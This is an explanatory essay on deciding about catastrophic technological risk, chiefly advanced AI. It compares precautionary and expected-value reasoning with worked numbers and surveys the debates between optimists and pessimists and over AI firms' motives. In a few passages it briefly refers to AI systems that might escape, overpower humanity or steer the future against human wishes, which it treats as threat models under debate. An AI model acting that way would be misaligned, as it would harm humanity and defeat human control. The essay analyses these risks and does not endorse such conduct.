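# Caution, precaution and expected value in decisions about catastrophic technological risk

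## The decision problem and the terms used to discuss it

Some technologies could bring large benefits but also carry a chance, often small or unknown, of an irreversible disaster. The usual examples are nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, large interventions in the climate and advanced artificial intelligence. Deciding whether to build or release such a technology is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An added difficulty is that a mistake may leave no one to learn from it. Two approaches dominate the debate. The precautionary principle is a family of rules, some mild and some strict, under which a serious possible harm can justify protective action before scientists have established that the harm is real. Expected-value reasoning multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Both approaches have serious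 critics, and some of the disagreement arises because people use the same words for different things.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) illustrates the problem on a small scale in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. A passenger is in a taxi with two close relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The annoyed driver proposes to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would decline.

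Suppose that everyone in the car has forty years left to live, and that a minute spent waiting is as bad as a minute of life lost. Forty years is about 21 million minutes, so risking them all to save five makes sense only if the chance of a crash is below roughly one in four million. The driver's 1% is about 40,000 times that. The number of passengers doesn't change the result, provided that everyone in the car shares the gain and the danger equally.

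Häggström uses the driver to discuss the release of powerful AI models. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which was then about to release GPT-5, and lists three differences. First, nobody has a reliable figure for the probability that a new model causes a catastrophe. Second, the stakes are far greater on both sides, with a product useful to many millions of people weighed against some eight billion lives. Third, Altman, unlike the driver, did not ask the people he would put at risk. Häggström thinks all three differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

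That is plausible for consent and less obvious for the other two. An unknown probability may be below 1% as easily as above it, so ignorance justifies restraint only if there is some rule for acting on ignorance. The precautionary principle is controversial because it provides such a rule. The ratio of gain to loss matters more than the absolute size of the stakes, and curing a disease is a much bigger gain than saving five minutes. But if the passengers are all of humanity, nobody is left to investigate the crash, mend the barrier and carry on, as people do after an ordinary crash, and the generations who would have come later never live.

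Häggström concedes that the medical model of informed consent does not work for decisions about catastrophic technological risk, because giving every affected person a veto would stop every large project. He asks instead for democratic approval by a well-informed electorate.

He also finds a precedent for risking everything. Before the first nuclear test, in July 1945, some physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them judged this very unlikely, but they ended their report by calling further work "highly desirable", because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". The test went ahead without igniting the atmosphere, and physicists now know that it could not have done so. The outcome does not show that the decision was sound, because a driver who attempts a jump with a 1% chance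 of failing also gets across 99 times in 100.

### Terms

A catastrophic risk, in the broad sense, is a chance of harm on a scale from which a society, or humanity, might not recover. Lawmakers and scholars set very different thresholds for it. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53*, 2025, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation). Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, the editors of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, put a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, according to a review of the book by Baum (2009). The two casualty figures differ by a factor of 200,000, and California's includes accidents from which a society would recover. Readers should therefore check which threshold a writer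 has in mind when an argument about AI refers to "catastrophic risk".

An existential risk is a chance of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future. The U.S. Code's definition (2022) covers only extinction. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains why most people who study the subject prefer the broader definition. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so the concern is early extinction. Some futures with survivors also look about as bad. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population living at subsistence level, with technological civilisation never recovering, or an oppressive regime might use advanced technology to take lasting control of the whole world.

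An outcome is irreversible when no later action can restore what it destroyed. Extinction meets this definition, but the label is harder to apply to anything short of extinction because, as Greaves notes, an observer writing just after a totalitarian takeover could not be certain that the regime would last. Calling the takeover irreversible is therefore a forecast about the centuries that follow, though it may be a good one. A case for caution often depends mainly on the claim that a harm "cannot be undone", and that claim needs evidence as much as the claim that the harm will happen.

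The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) lists five common uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event that may or may not occur, the cause of such an event, its probability, its probability multiplied by its severity, and the condition of choosing when the probabilities are known. Probability multiplied by severity became an established meaning through the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power plants, and some analysts now regard it as the only correct one. Decision theorists use the fifth meaning when they contrast decisions under risk, where the probabilities are available, with decisions under uncertainty, where they are missing or incomplete.

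Strictly speaking, only choices involving dice, coins and the like are decisions under risk. Applying the term to any other choice involves some simplification. The simplification does little harm for a machine part with a long record of failures, and rather more for a new kind of part whose failure rate experts have had to guess. It does the most harm for a technology that could end civilisation, because there is no record of any technology having done so.

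Deep uncertainty is a situation in which people cannot agree on the probabilities, or even on the list of possible outcomes. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research institute RAND, adds that experts may disagree about which model of the system to use and how to value the results. People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about values, so research alone may not resolve that disagreement.

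The expected value of an option is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Maximin ignores the probabilities and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, tested maximin on a New Yorker with two job offers. One job is dull, badly paid and in New York, and the other is excellent but in Chicago, which means taking a plane that might crash. Because dying in a crash is worse than having a poor job, maximin requires taking the New York job, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. By the same reasoning, nobody could ever cross a street, or drive over a bridge in case it collapsed. Maximin therefore gives the right answer in the case of the reckless taxi driver, but it would also have stopped the family from getting into the taxi.

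Harsanyi argues that maximin lets a single possible outcome determine the decision, however unlikely that outcome is. He was criticizing the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to choose the basic principles of a just society, and he granted that it sometimes gives sensible results. His examples of the flight, the street and the bridge involve everyday dangers with familiar odds, and they refute maximin as a general rule for living. Whether maximin does better when the odds are unknown and the loss is total is a separate question, which defenders of strong precaution have discussed at length.

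Calibrated caution lies between the two rules. Its strength rises and falls with the evidence of danger and the size of the stakes. The term is a convenient label for a family of views, and no school goes by that name. The California legislature expressed one of these views when it wrote that AI developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

### A worked example

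Formal decision theory usually begins with a table that has a row for each possible act and a column for each way the world might turn out. The philosopher Casey Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, calls it a state-consequence matrix. Here is about the simplest one that captures the problem, in arbitrary units of value:

| | If the technology proves safe | If it proves catastrophic |
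|---|---|---|
| Build | +100 | −10,000 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

Let *p* stand for the probability that the technology proves catastrophic. The expected value of building is then

100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 100 − 10,100 × *p*.

Not building is worth 0, so building has the higher expected value when *p* is below 100/10,100, or about 0.99%. The project's expected value is +49.5 at a probability of 0.5%, −1 at 1%, and −910 at 10%. In general, the break-even probability equals the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. A catastrophe ten times as bad would lower it to about 0.1%, and a benefit ten times as large would raise it to about 9%.

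Maximin compares only the worst possible result of each option. The worst result of building is −10,000 and the worst result of not building is 0, so maximin forbids the project at any probability of catastrophe above zero, whether one in a trillion or one in two.

Even in this small table, each rule has an awkward feature. Under maximin, evidence about how likely the disaster is makes no difference unless it rules the disaster out, so there is little point in safety research that only lowers the probability. Under expected value, a small difference in the probability can reverse the decision. Someone who puts it at 0.9% should build and someone who puts it at 1.1% should refuse, but nobody can estimate the danger of an unprecedented technology to within a fifth of a percentage point.

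As Helgeson points out, a decision-maker who has such a table has already worked out which acts and contingencies to consider, and under deep uncertainty that may be the hardest part of the job. This table has only two rows, but a real developer could also build a small version and watch it, wait five years, or build the technology and keep a means of shutting it down. Most proposals for calibrated caution in effect add rows of this kind.

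### Three questions that get run together

People who argue about a project like this one are often answering different questions: what will probably happen, what is worth risking, and what should be done now. In the worked example, the answer to the first is *p*, and the answer to the second is the highest *p* that anyone should accept. Answering the third requires both of those and several other things.

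According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of human extinction that a person would accept in developing AI. Aaronson gives his own as 2%, and he does not think a lower risk is a good enough reason to halt development. Many people find the figure shocking. Aaronson defends it by arguing that humanity faces plenty of other threats without advanced AI, and that AI might save it from some of them.

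His defence in effect challenges the zeros in the bottom row of the table. Suppose that not building leaves a 1% chance of an equally bad catastrophe from some other source, and that building would remove that chance. Not building is then worth −100, and the break-even probability for the project doubles to about 1.98%. People who seem to disagree about how much risk to tolerate may therefore disagree about how dangerous the world already is.

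Häggström doesn't name his Faust parameter, but says it is far above 10⁻³⁰, a risk smaller than that of crossing a street, and far below the present danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages. If he is right about the danger, AI development exceeds both his limit and Aaronson's. The disagreement that matters between two such people would be about the size of the danger, and evidence could help them narrow it. If two people both put the danger at 1%, but one would accept a 2% risk and the other only one in a million, a better forecast would not resolve their disagreement unless it moved the estimate past one of those limits.

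Forecasts are hard to improve in this field, and AI adds an obstacle of its own. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2024) observes that if people can now describe a route to disaster in detail, finding it doesn't take superhuman intelligence. It is reasonable for a sceptic to ask for a detailed scenario, but the request may be impossible to meet.

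Deciding what to do now can also require a different standard of evidence from deciding what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an aircraft engine that may have a serious defect. Scientists ask for strong evidence before they accept that an effect exists, because false findings do lasting damage to a body of knowledge. But an airline would be reckless to wait for evidence that strong before grounding the plane. "There is no proof that this is dangerous" can therefore be scientifically accurate and still be a poor reason to take off. Grounding the plane also does not show that the engine was faulty, which people forget more often.

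Someone deciding on a single project also needs to know whether the same rule will be applied to later ones, because small risks accumulate. Häggström warns against applying a Faust parameter to one product at a time, since a company that accepts a 2% risk for one model will presumably accept it for the next, and so will its competitors. If the risks are independent, 35 releases at 2% each make extinction more likely than not. In the worked example, a project with a 0.9% chance of catastrophe passes the expected-value test, and so does each of the 76 that might follow it, but a society that built all 77 would probably not survive them.

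People can also mistake a forecast about others' behaviour for a reason to act. Altman said in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible", which may well be true as a prediction. The mathematician John von Neumann had already rejected this idea as advice in a 1955 essay that Nielsen quotes, where he wrote that what could be done "is no index to what should be done".

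## What makes someone an optimist or a pessimist about technology

People who argue about dangerous technologies often call one another optimists and pessimists. Each label combines four things that can vary independently: a forecast, a judgment of how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, a preferred policy, and a belief about whether people can change the result.

Two people may both expect AI to take over most paid work, but one looks forward to the leisure while the other dreads it, because they have different values. The journalist Jasmine Sun told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours in a June 2026 interview that many people who work in AI sincerely believe technology leads to longer and happier lives. She was more disturbed by a broad sense among them that technology follows its own course whatever people want. Someone with both beliefs is optimistic about the future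 but sees little point in trying to steer it.

Some writers confusingly call anyone who expects rapid technical progress a techno-optimist. By that definition, the people most afraid of AI are among the greatest optimists. In *On optimism and pessimism standing at the brink*, Häggström (2024) instead uses "optimism" and "pessimism" for beliefs about whether the consequences will be good, which is more useful in debates about risk.

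### How much good, how surely, and by what means

In *Techno-Optimism*, the philosopher John Danaher defines optimism as a stance, a set of beliefs and attitudes held over time, that the good does or will prevail over the bad. A techno-optimist also holds that technology plays a key role in bringing this about. Danaher gives Jeff Bezos as a classic example. In 2019, when a journalist asked Bezos, then the head of Amazon, how people could deal with climate change, he answered that "you can invent your way out of any box".

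Danaher rejects a looser definition, on which an optimist merely thinks that things are getting better. If life is mostly bad and everyone starts to receive an extra ice cream each week, life has improved, but hardly by enough to justify optimism. His own definition allows for stronger and weaker forms:

| Techno-optimism | How far the good prevails | How certain this is | What technology contributes |
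|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | By a long distance | Certain or necessary | It is necessary and sufficient |
| Moderate | By a moderate distance | More probable than not | It is important |
| Weak | By a small margin | Possible | It is important but not decisive |

People can mix entries from different rows. They can also be optimistic about the present without being optimistic about the future. Danaher's main example of optimism about the present is the psychologist Steven Pinker, who argues that life expectancy, poverty, infectious disease and much else have improved greatly over the past 250 to 300 years. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind, are often gloomy about the present but expect great things later. Other optimists think life is already good but that this good could easily be lost, which gives them a strong reason for caution.

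Danaher also follows the philosopher Paul Prescott in separating pessimism from fatalism and cynicism. Fatalists think that nobody can change the future, but they can still expect it to be very good. Cynics, in Prescott's sense, think that human beings are essentially bad, which is different from doubting the motives of particular companies or campaigners. A cynic can still be a techno-optimist who expects machines to save people from themselves.

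Danaher argues that the case for techno-optimism needs four premises. It must state the present or predicted facts, set standards of value, judge that the facts come out well by those standards, and claim that technology is a large part of the reason. Critics attack all four. Some dispute the standards, arguing that a simple life may be better than a rich one. Optimists reply by citing so many measures of progress that a critic would have to reject nearly all of them. Others argue that people get used to each improvement and end up no happier, which is a fair objection about happiness but a weak one against gains such as longer lives or fewer deadly diseases. Environmental critics argue that growth uses up finite resources. Optimists cite the aluminium drinks can, which weighed 85 grams in the 1950s and 12.75 grams by 2011, but lighter cans don't help much if total use keeps rising.

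Two other objections matter more for technologies that could end in catastrophe. The first is that technology alone guarantees nothing, because people can use it for harm, and few would call the atomic bomb a reason for optimism. Danaher accepts this and argues that a society also needs institutions to choose among ideas. He thinks no present institution selects directly for the good of humanity, since markets favour profitable ideas and democracies favour popular ones. The second objection is that nobody can foresee technological change more than a few years ahead, so confidence about the distant future amounts to faith. Danaher calls this "in a sense, unassailable", but adds that it counts just as much against confident pessimism.

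Danaher defends a modest claim, that it is at least possible that technology will help the good to prevail. He argues that this depends partly on what people do together, and that believing they can succeed makes them more likely to try, so they should cultivate the belief and act on it. To show that such beliefs help, he cites psychological research, including studies of patients with HIV or breast cancer in which those who thought they could influence their health tended to do better. This is thin support for a claim about humanity. Confidence may have helped the patients by reducing stress, which has no obvious counterpart in a society, and the less ill patients may have been more hopeful to begin with. An engineer who is sure that a dangerous project will turn out well may also check it less carefully. Danaher tries to guard against this by recommending a belief in people's power to act,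 not a belief that all will be well, but people who hold the first belief can easily come to hold the second.

### Optimism as a reason to act

The economist Paul Romer drew a similar distinction in 2016, between complacent and conditional optimism. In *Conditional Optimism*, he compares complacent optimism to the feeling of a child waiting for presents, and conditional optimism to that of a child who wants a treehouse and works out that it will take wood, nails and some help from friends. Pinker (2018) adopted the distinction in *Enlightenment Now*.

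Romer tries to explain why natural resource prices showed no long-run tendency to rise over two centuries, even though the quantities people extracted each year grew by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. He thinks progress happens because people respond to incentives, often small ones, and that bad incentives produce harmful progress. His example is cheaper ways of extracting fossil fuels, whose market price leaves out the damage from their emissions. Because he is optimistic about invention, he wants government to intervene with a tax on greenhouse gases that starts very low and rises steadily, so that inventors immediately start looking for ways to avoid it.

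Romer also believes that pessimism hinders action because it encourages denial and apathy. He gives no data for this, and he admits that optimists can easily become complacent.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. Optimism, for him, is the view that people can therefore overcome any problem that the laws of nature allow them to overcome, provided they learn how in time. He contrasts this with blind optimism, which means acting as if one knew that nothing would go wrong, as when someone declares a ship unsinkable, and blind pessimism, which means avoiding everything not known to be safe. He counts the precautionary principle as blind pessimism and objects that existing ways of life have unforeseen dangers too. A society that gave up research might meet a plague or an asteroid that it could have learned to stop.

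Romer's treehouse analogy and Deutsch's argument about the growth of knowledge don't quite fit an irreversible disaster. Children can remove a plank they nailed in the wrong place, but after extinction nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Romer and Deutsch could reply that people should learn about the danger before they build. That is a good reply, but it makes their optimism compatible with delaying a technology for a long time.

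Nielsen takes this problem more seriously than either of them. He expects people to discover what he calls recipes for ruin, simple instructions that a small group could follow cheaply to do catastrophic damage. He also expects superintelligent AI, which would be far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to speed up the discovery. This is a darker forecast than many pessimists would make. Nielsen still wants to be an optimist, because he thinks optimists are the people with the drive to make the future, whether good or bad. He distinguishes wise optimists, who face the danger and work to overcome it, from foolish ones, who deny it like a cancer patient who decides to "choose optimism" and carries on as though nothing were wrong. He calls the resulting programme "coceleration", which means accelerating safety along with capabilities, including kinds of safety that markets will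 not supply. It is related to differential technology development, the policy of advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

The cancer comparison depends on the danger being established. Ignoring a tumour is foolish because a doctor has found one, but well-informed people disagree about whether superintelligent AI would be catastrophic. Nielsen partly concedes this when he calls the deniers' optimism foolish "if there really is xrisk" (existential risk). Readers therefore have to decide how large the danger is before they can apply his labels.

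### Optimism and pessimism as errors

In 2017 Häggström used "optimism" and "pessimism" to mean distortions of the evidence, which nobody should want. Someone who gave a technology a 99% chance of turning out well would not be an optimist in this sense if the evidence supported that figure. By 2024 he had returned to the ordinary meanings and was asking whether it is worse to be too hopeful or too gloomy.

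Too much optimism about a technology may lead decision-makers to release something unsafe, and too much pessimism may lead researchers and the public to give up. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that the bad forecast should take priority over the good one. Häggström thinks the harm pessimism does depends on what it is about. Mistaken pessimism about alignment, the technical task of making an AI system's goals match what people want, may discourage some researchers, but he expects many to keep working on it because the question is so interesting. He thinks mistaken pessimism about the social task of agreeing not to build a system that might kill everyone is worse, because the belief that rivals will never hold back gives each company or country a reason to race and so tends to come true.

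He also came to think that experts who are pessimistic about alignment should say so. If they keep quiet, a falsely reassuring consensus may encourage a developer to release a system that looked safe in the laboratory but isn't.

A person can be optimistic about the technical problem and pessimistic about the social one. Häggström gives the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, who was optimistic about alignment but extremely pessimistic about China's willingness to hold back. His 2024 report *Situational Awareness* recommended that the United States race ahead. Someone who was pessimistic about alignment but optimistic about China's restraint would naturally recommend a treaty, though the two might be equally optimistic overall.

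### The case for each side

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses it alongside texts from two groups of critics. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology created, and that "everything good is downstream of growth". He sees entrepreneurs and markets as the drivers of progress and regulators as obstacles to it. His most forceful claim is that deaths AI would have prevented if nobody had held it back are a form of murder.

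Refusing a technology also has victims, even if nobody can name them. In the worked example, the lives a technology would save should be counted as part of the benefit of building it. The argument from delay can therefore justify taking a larger risk, but decision-makers still need to estimate that risk.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are the best-known pessimists about AI, but they reject that description and consider themselves realists by disposition. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, an online supplement to the book, they describe themselves as much more "optimistic and gung-ho" than the average person about nuclear power, genetic engineering, nanotechnology and drug development. They think they are somewhat less worried than most people about nuclear war and the worst climate scenarios. They expect the future to be wonderful if humanity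 avoids wiping itself out, and they believe humanity can halt AI development.

They argue that developers of superintelligent AI have very little ability to choose which future it steers towards, and that most of the possible futures are bad. They compare hopeful scenarios to the prediction that in two hundred years there will be exactly eight whales, all of them purple. A book full of stories that end that way would not make the outcome any more likely.

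The comparison between good outcomes and purple whales works only if developers can't learn to steer AI systems reliably. A narrow outcome is improbable when nobody is aiming at it, but engineers often hit narrow targets when they have the means to aim.

Andreessen would mostly agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about most technologies, but they disagree about whether superintelligent AI is like the others. Andreessen argues from technology as a whole, while Yudkowsky and Soares consider machines that can plan, escape and build still more powerful machines a special case. The long record of useful inventions supports Andreessen's view of AI only if AI resembles those inventions, so evidence about how AI systems behave is more relevant to this dispute than another list of past successes.

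Some critics of AI fit neither side. Oldenburg and Papyshev's third text comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), whose researchers want technology to serve marginalised communities and defend refusing harmful systems even when they are feasible. They are concerned with harms that people already suffer, such as surveillance and discrimination. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three traditions present the future of AI as predetermined. Their own material does not fit this claim well, because the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the existential-risk group in their comparison, calls for an "off switch", and DAIR holds that people can reshape AI or reject it. One text per tradition is also limited evidence for a general claim.

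### Between the camps

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, instead sort people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects, such as regulation, professional norms and organisational inertia. Many heads of AI companies are high on the first measure and low on the second, because they expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues group some of the industry's strongest critics with them, because these critics also concentrate on the pace of AI capabilities. People who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them are low on the first measure and high on the second.

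Kapoor and colleagues say the debate is missing people who take both sides seriously. In medicine, enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years however quickly AI finds new drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the bottleneck and then ask how to make trials faster. They were announcing a new research organisation, so they had some interest in presenting this approach as missing, though they acknowledge that others already work on it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had made the related complaint that utopians and dystopians both tend to treat AI as something like a separate species.

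The chart leaves out whether the outcome will be good, so it shows how much the company heads and their fiercest critics have in common. It is less fair to critics such as Yudkowsky and Soares, who do take bottlenecks into account. They think a superintelligent AI would overcome the existing ones, and they want to add another by halting development before anyone builds such an AI. Kapoor and colleagues also rely on a forecast, that human and organisational change will keep setting the pace. They want to make society's resilience central to managing AI risks, but if their forecast is wrong, there may be too little time to build that resilience.

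### A 15% chance of doom

Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, put her "P(doom)" at 15% in *Personalized GPTs Are Here* (2023), an episode of The New York Times podcast *Hard Fork*. The term is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that Khan thought this low enough to make her views techno-optimistic, which bewildered experts. Khan may not have used that exact word, but Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve it for a probability about a thousand times lower, or roughly one in 6,700.

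Khan could well qualify as a techno-optimist under Danaher's definitions. A moderate techno-optimist need only think that the good will more likely than not prevail, and an 85% chance of avoiding doom easily allows for that. But the definition doesn't account for how bad the other 15% would be. With the payoffs in the worked example, a project with a 15% chance of catastrophe has an expected value of −1,415. A 15% risk is also more than seven times the 2% that Aaronson would accept. A moderate techno-optimist could therefore oppose the project without inconsistency.

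Khan's policy had little to do with whether she was called an optimist or with her estimate of the chance of doom. At Stanford that same month, she warned the industry that there was "no exemption" from antitrust law, as reported in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Delivers a Warning to Big Tech About A.I.* (Crawford, 2023). An official could enforce competition law against AI companies whether she put the chance of doom at 15% or at zero. Andreessen, who proudly calls himself an optimist, sees regulators as an impediment.

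A higher estimate of catastrophic risk does not determine whether someone is an optimist or a pessimist either. In *Living with a 50% P(AI Doom)* (2026), Liron Shapira calls himself a techno-optimist in the short term, though he puts his P(doom) at 50%. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a fifty-fifty chance would be more than enough to justify an aggressive international response. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restrictions on AI development without offering a low probability of their own. They consider all such estimates unreliable and favour policies that would help across a wide range of them.

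Examples of a few prominent people can show that optimists and pessimists about technology don't always support the policies their labels suggest, but not how often this happens. It is still reasonable to expect a self-described techno-optimist to welcome new drugs and power stations, since a society can usually recover from their worst accidents. The label is a poor guide to someone's views on a technology that might cause an irreversible catastrophe. Their support for a halt depends more on how probable they think the catastrophe is, how much risk they would accept for the benefits, and whether they expect rivals to stop as well.

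## The cynic's claims about motives and futility

Some cynics about dangerous technology claim that people predict catastrophe or utopia to sell their products, win favourable laws or draw attention away from harm they are already doing. Others claim that nothing can be done, because competition or human nature will override caution. Some people hold both views, but the two are hard to reconcile. A company that warns of disaster to win a favourable law must expect the law to change what its rivals do, and if a law can do that, caution is not futile.

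### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle gave the argument from motives its best-known form in 1983. Baptists in the American South campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close. Yandle argued that a regulation does best politically when it has both kinds of supporter, since the Baptists supply a moral case and the bootleggers have money at stake. In a 2023 essay, Andreessen applied this to AI, casting people who sincerely fear it as the Baptists and company heads who would profit from rules that keep out competitors as the bootleggers.

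The Baptists in this story also have rich patrons. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) lists some of the funding for research on existential risk. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation started by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI (not all of it about existential risk) and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. The Future of Life Institute, which later called for a pause in AI development, began with $10 million from Elon Musk.

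Cremer and Kemp object more to the field's ideas than to its funding. They argue that its dominant approach depends on three uncommon beliefs: that people should explore becoming something more than human, that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, and that the far future usually matters more than the present. Few people would call it an existential catastrophe if humanity lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom's original definition of existential risk puts that outcome in the same category as dying in a nuclear war. In the 2024 version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp add that the field's values suit the interests of elites who are contributing to the danger, and that its recommendations could do more harm than good.

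This is a strong case for letting more people decide which futures count as disasters, but not for thinking that disasters are unlikely. Cremer and Kemp call the study of global catastrophes "vital", and when they criticised the field they worked at two of its main institutes, one at Oxford and one at Cambridge.

Other academic critics go further. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that institutes close to the industry help it spread both apocalyptic and utopian speculation about AI. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that few considered the power of the big technology companies, which is a real gap in that literature. But Bareis and colleagues also name Andreessen among the people whose ties to Vice President JD Vance moved existential risk to the centre of American policy, although Andreessen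 regards slowing AI down as a form of murder. If a theory of motives puts him on the same side as the people he attacks, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it.

### Sacks against Amodei

Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for American legislation on 30 November 2026. The legislation would require risk assessments and independent audits, place outside evaluators inside AI companies, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training runs and releases. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that an industry gets written for its own benefit. He wrote that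 "these are fixed costs that big labs can absorb."

The economics behind this is sound. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and all of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million. How much this matters depends on which companies the law covers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) carries an October post in which Sacks wrote that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. The draft set its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations used in training, and he expected the bill eventually to cover most of Silicon Valley. A fixed threshold does cover more companies as computing gets cheaper. Legislators could fix that by raising the threshold over time, whatever Amodei's motives are.

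Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a sociological version of the charge. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but points out that Amodei's earlier proposals, published in September, all benefit Anthropic. They would make the whole industry adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public", and doubts that evaluators with desks at an AI company would stay independent for long when the company could offer them far better-paid jobs. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, likewise thinks that the leading companies could sincerely want a slower pace and also benefit from it.

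### What a motive can prove

The bootleggers' profits are not evidence about whether drinking on Sundays does harm. But a speaker's motive does affect how much a listener should learn from a warning. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a technology is seriously dangerous, and the head of a company that makes it then warns that it is. If company heads would give this warning 90% of the time when the danger is real and, because warnings make good publicity, 60% of the time when it isn't, the listener's estimate should rise to only about 14%.

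Now suppose that the speaker will lose their job for giving the warning. Perhaps half the people in that position would give it if the danger were real, and one in twenty if it were not. The same listener should then raise their estimate of the probability that the danger is real from 10% to about 53%. These figures are invented, but in general a warning is good evidence when people would seldom give it unless it were true.

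The most cynical view is that the speaker would give the warning just as often whether or not the danger was real. In that case the warning carries no information, and the estimate stays at 10%. Even this cynic therefore has no reason to go below their starting figure, which itself needs support from other evidence. People who say "they would say that, wouldn't they" often treat the danger as imaginary, but a speaker's motives alone don't justify that conclusion.

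Some people have made personal sacrifices to warn about AI. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) cite the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 mainly so that he could criticise the company freely. They also mention whistleblowers who complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting the authorities to safety risks. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI did not see all warnings about danger as useful publicity.

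Swoboda and colleagues add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the risks of their products. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the risk of cancer doesn't make cigarettes more appealing, while software that could supposedly overpower humanity may well impress customers or investors. Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, so anyone who questions the motives of company heads has reason to question his too.

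Some parts of Amodei's plan would burden Anthropic, while others would demand little of it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should mostly remain free to pass stricter laws, and that complying with a federal law should not protect AI companies from being sued. A company that only wanted to capture its regulator would probably want the opposite on both points. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, and the company had just put off training its next model by six weeks. Still, proposals place little burden on a company until they become law, and Anthropic would be better placed than most companies to cope with these.

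*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September Sacks told the two companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop asking for an approval regime or an exemption from antitrust law that would let them "form a cartel". He was in effect asking them to show their sincerity by acting alone. Slowing down on those terms would be excellent evidence that they believe their own warnings, but failing to do so is much weaker evidence that they don't. A company can sincerely want a limit that applies to everyone and still carry on until there is one, just as a fisherman can keep fishing while calling for a limit on everyone's catch.

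The test applies to Sacks as well. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the campaign group Revolving Door Project, describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments, and rules that burden start-ups hurt their investors. This interest does not make his point about fixed costs wrong. He and Amodei also disagree about the danger: in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fear of AI "is becoming a panic". Someone who thinks the danger is small will find almost any costly safety law suspicious, so better evidence about the danger would do more to settle their dispute than more scrutiny of either man's finances.

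### Do stories about extinction distract people?

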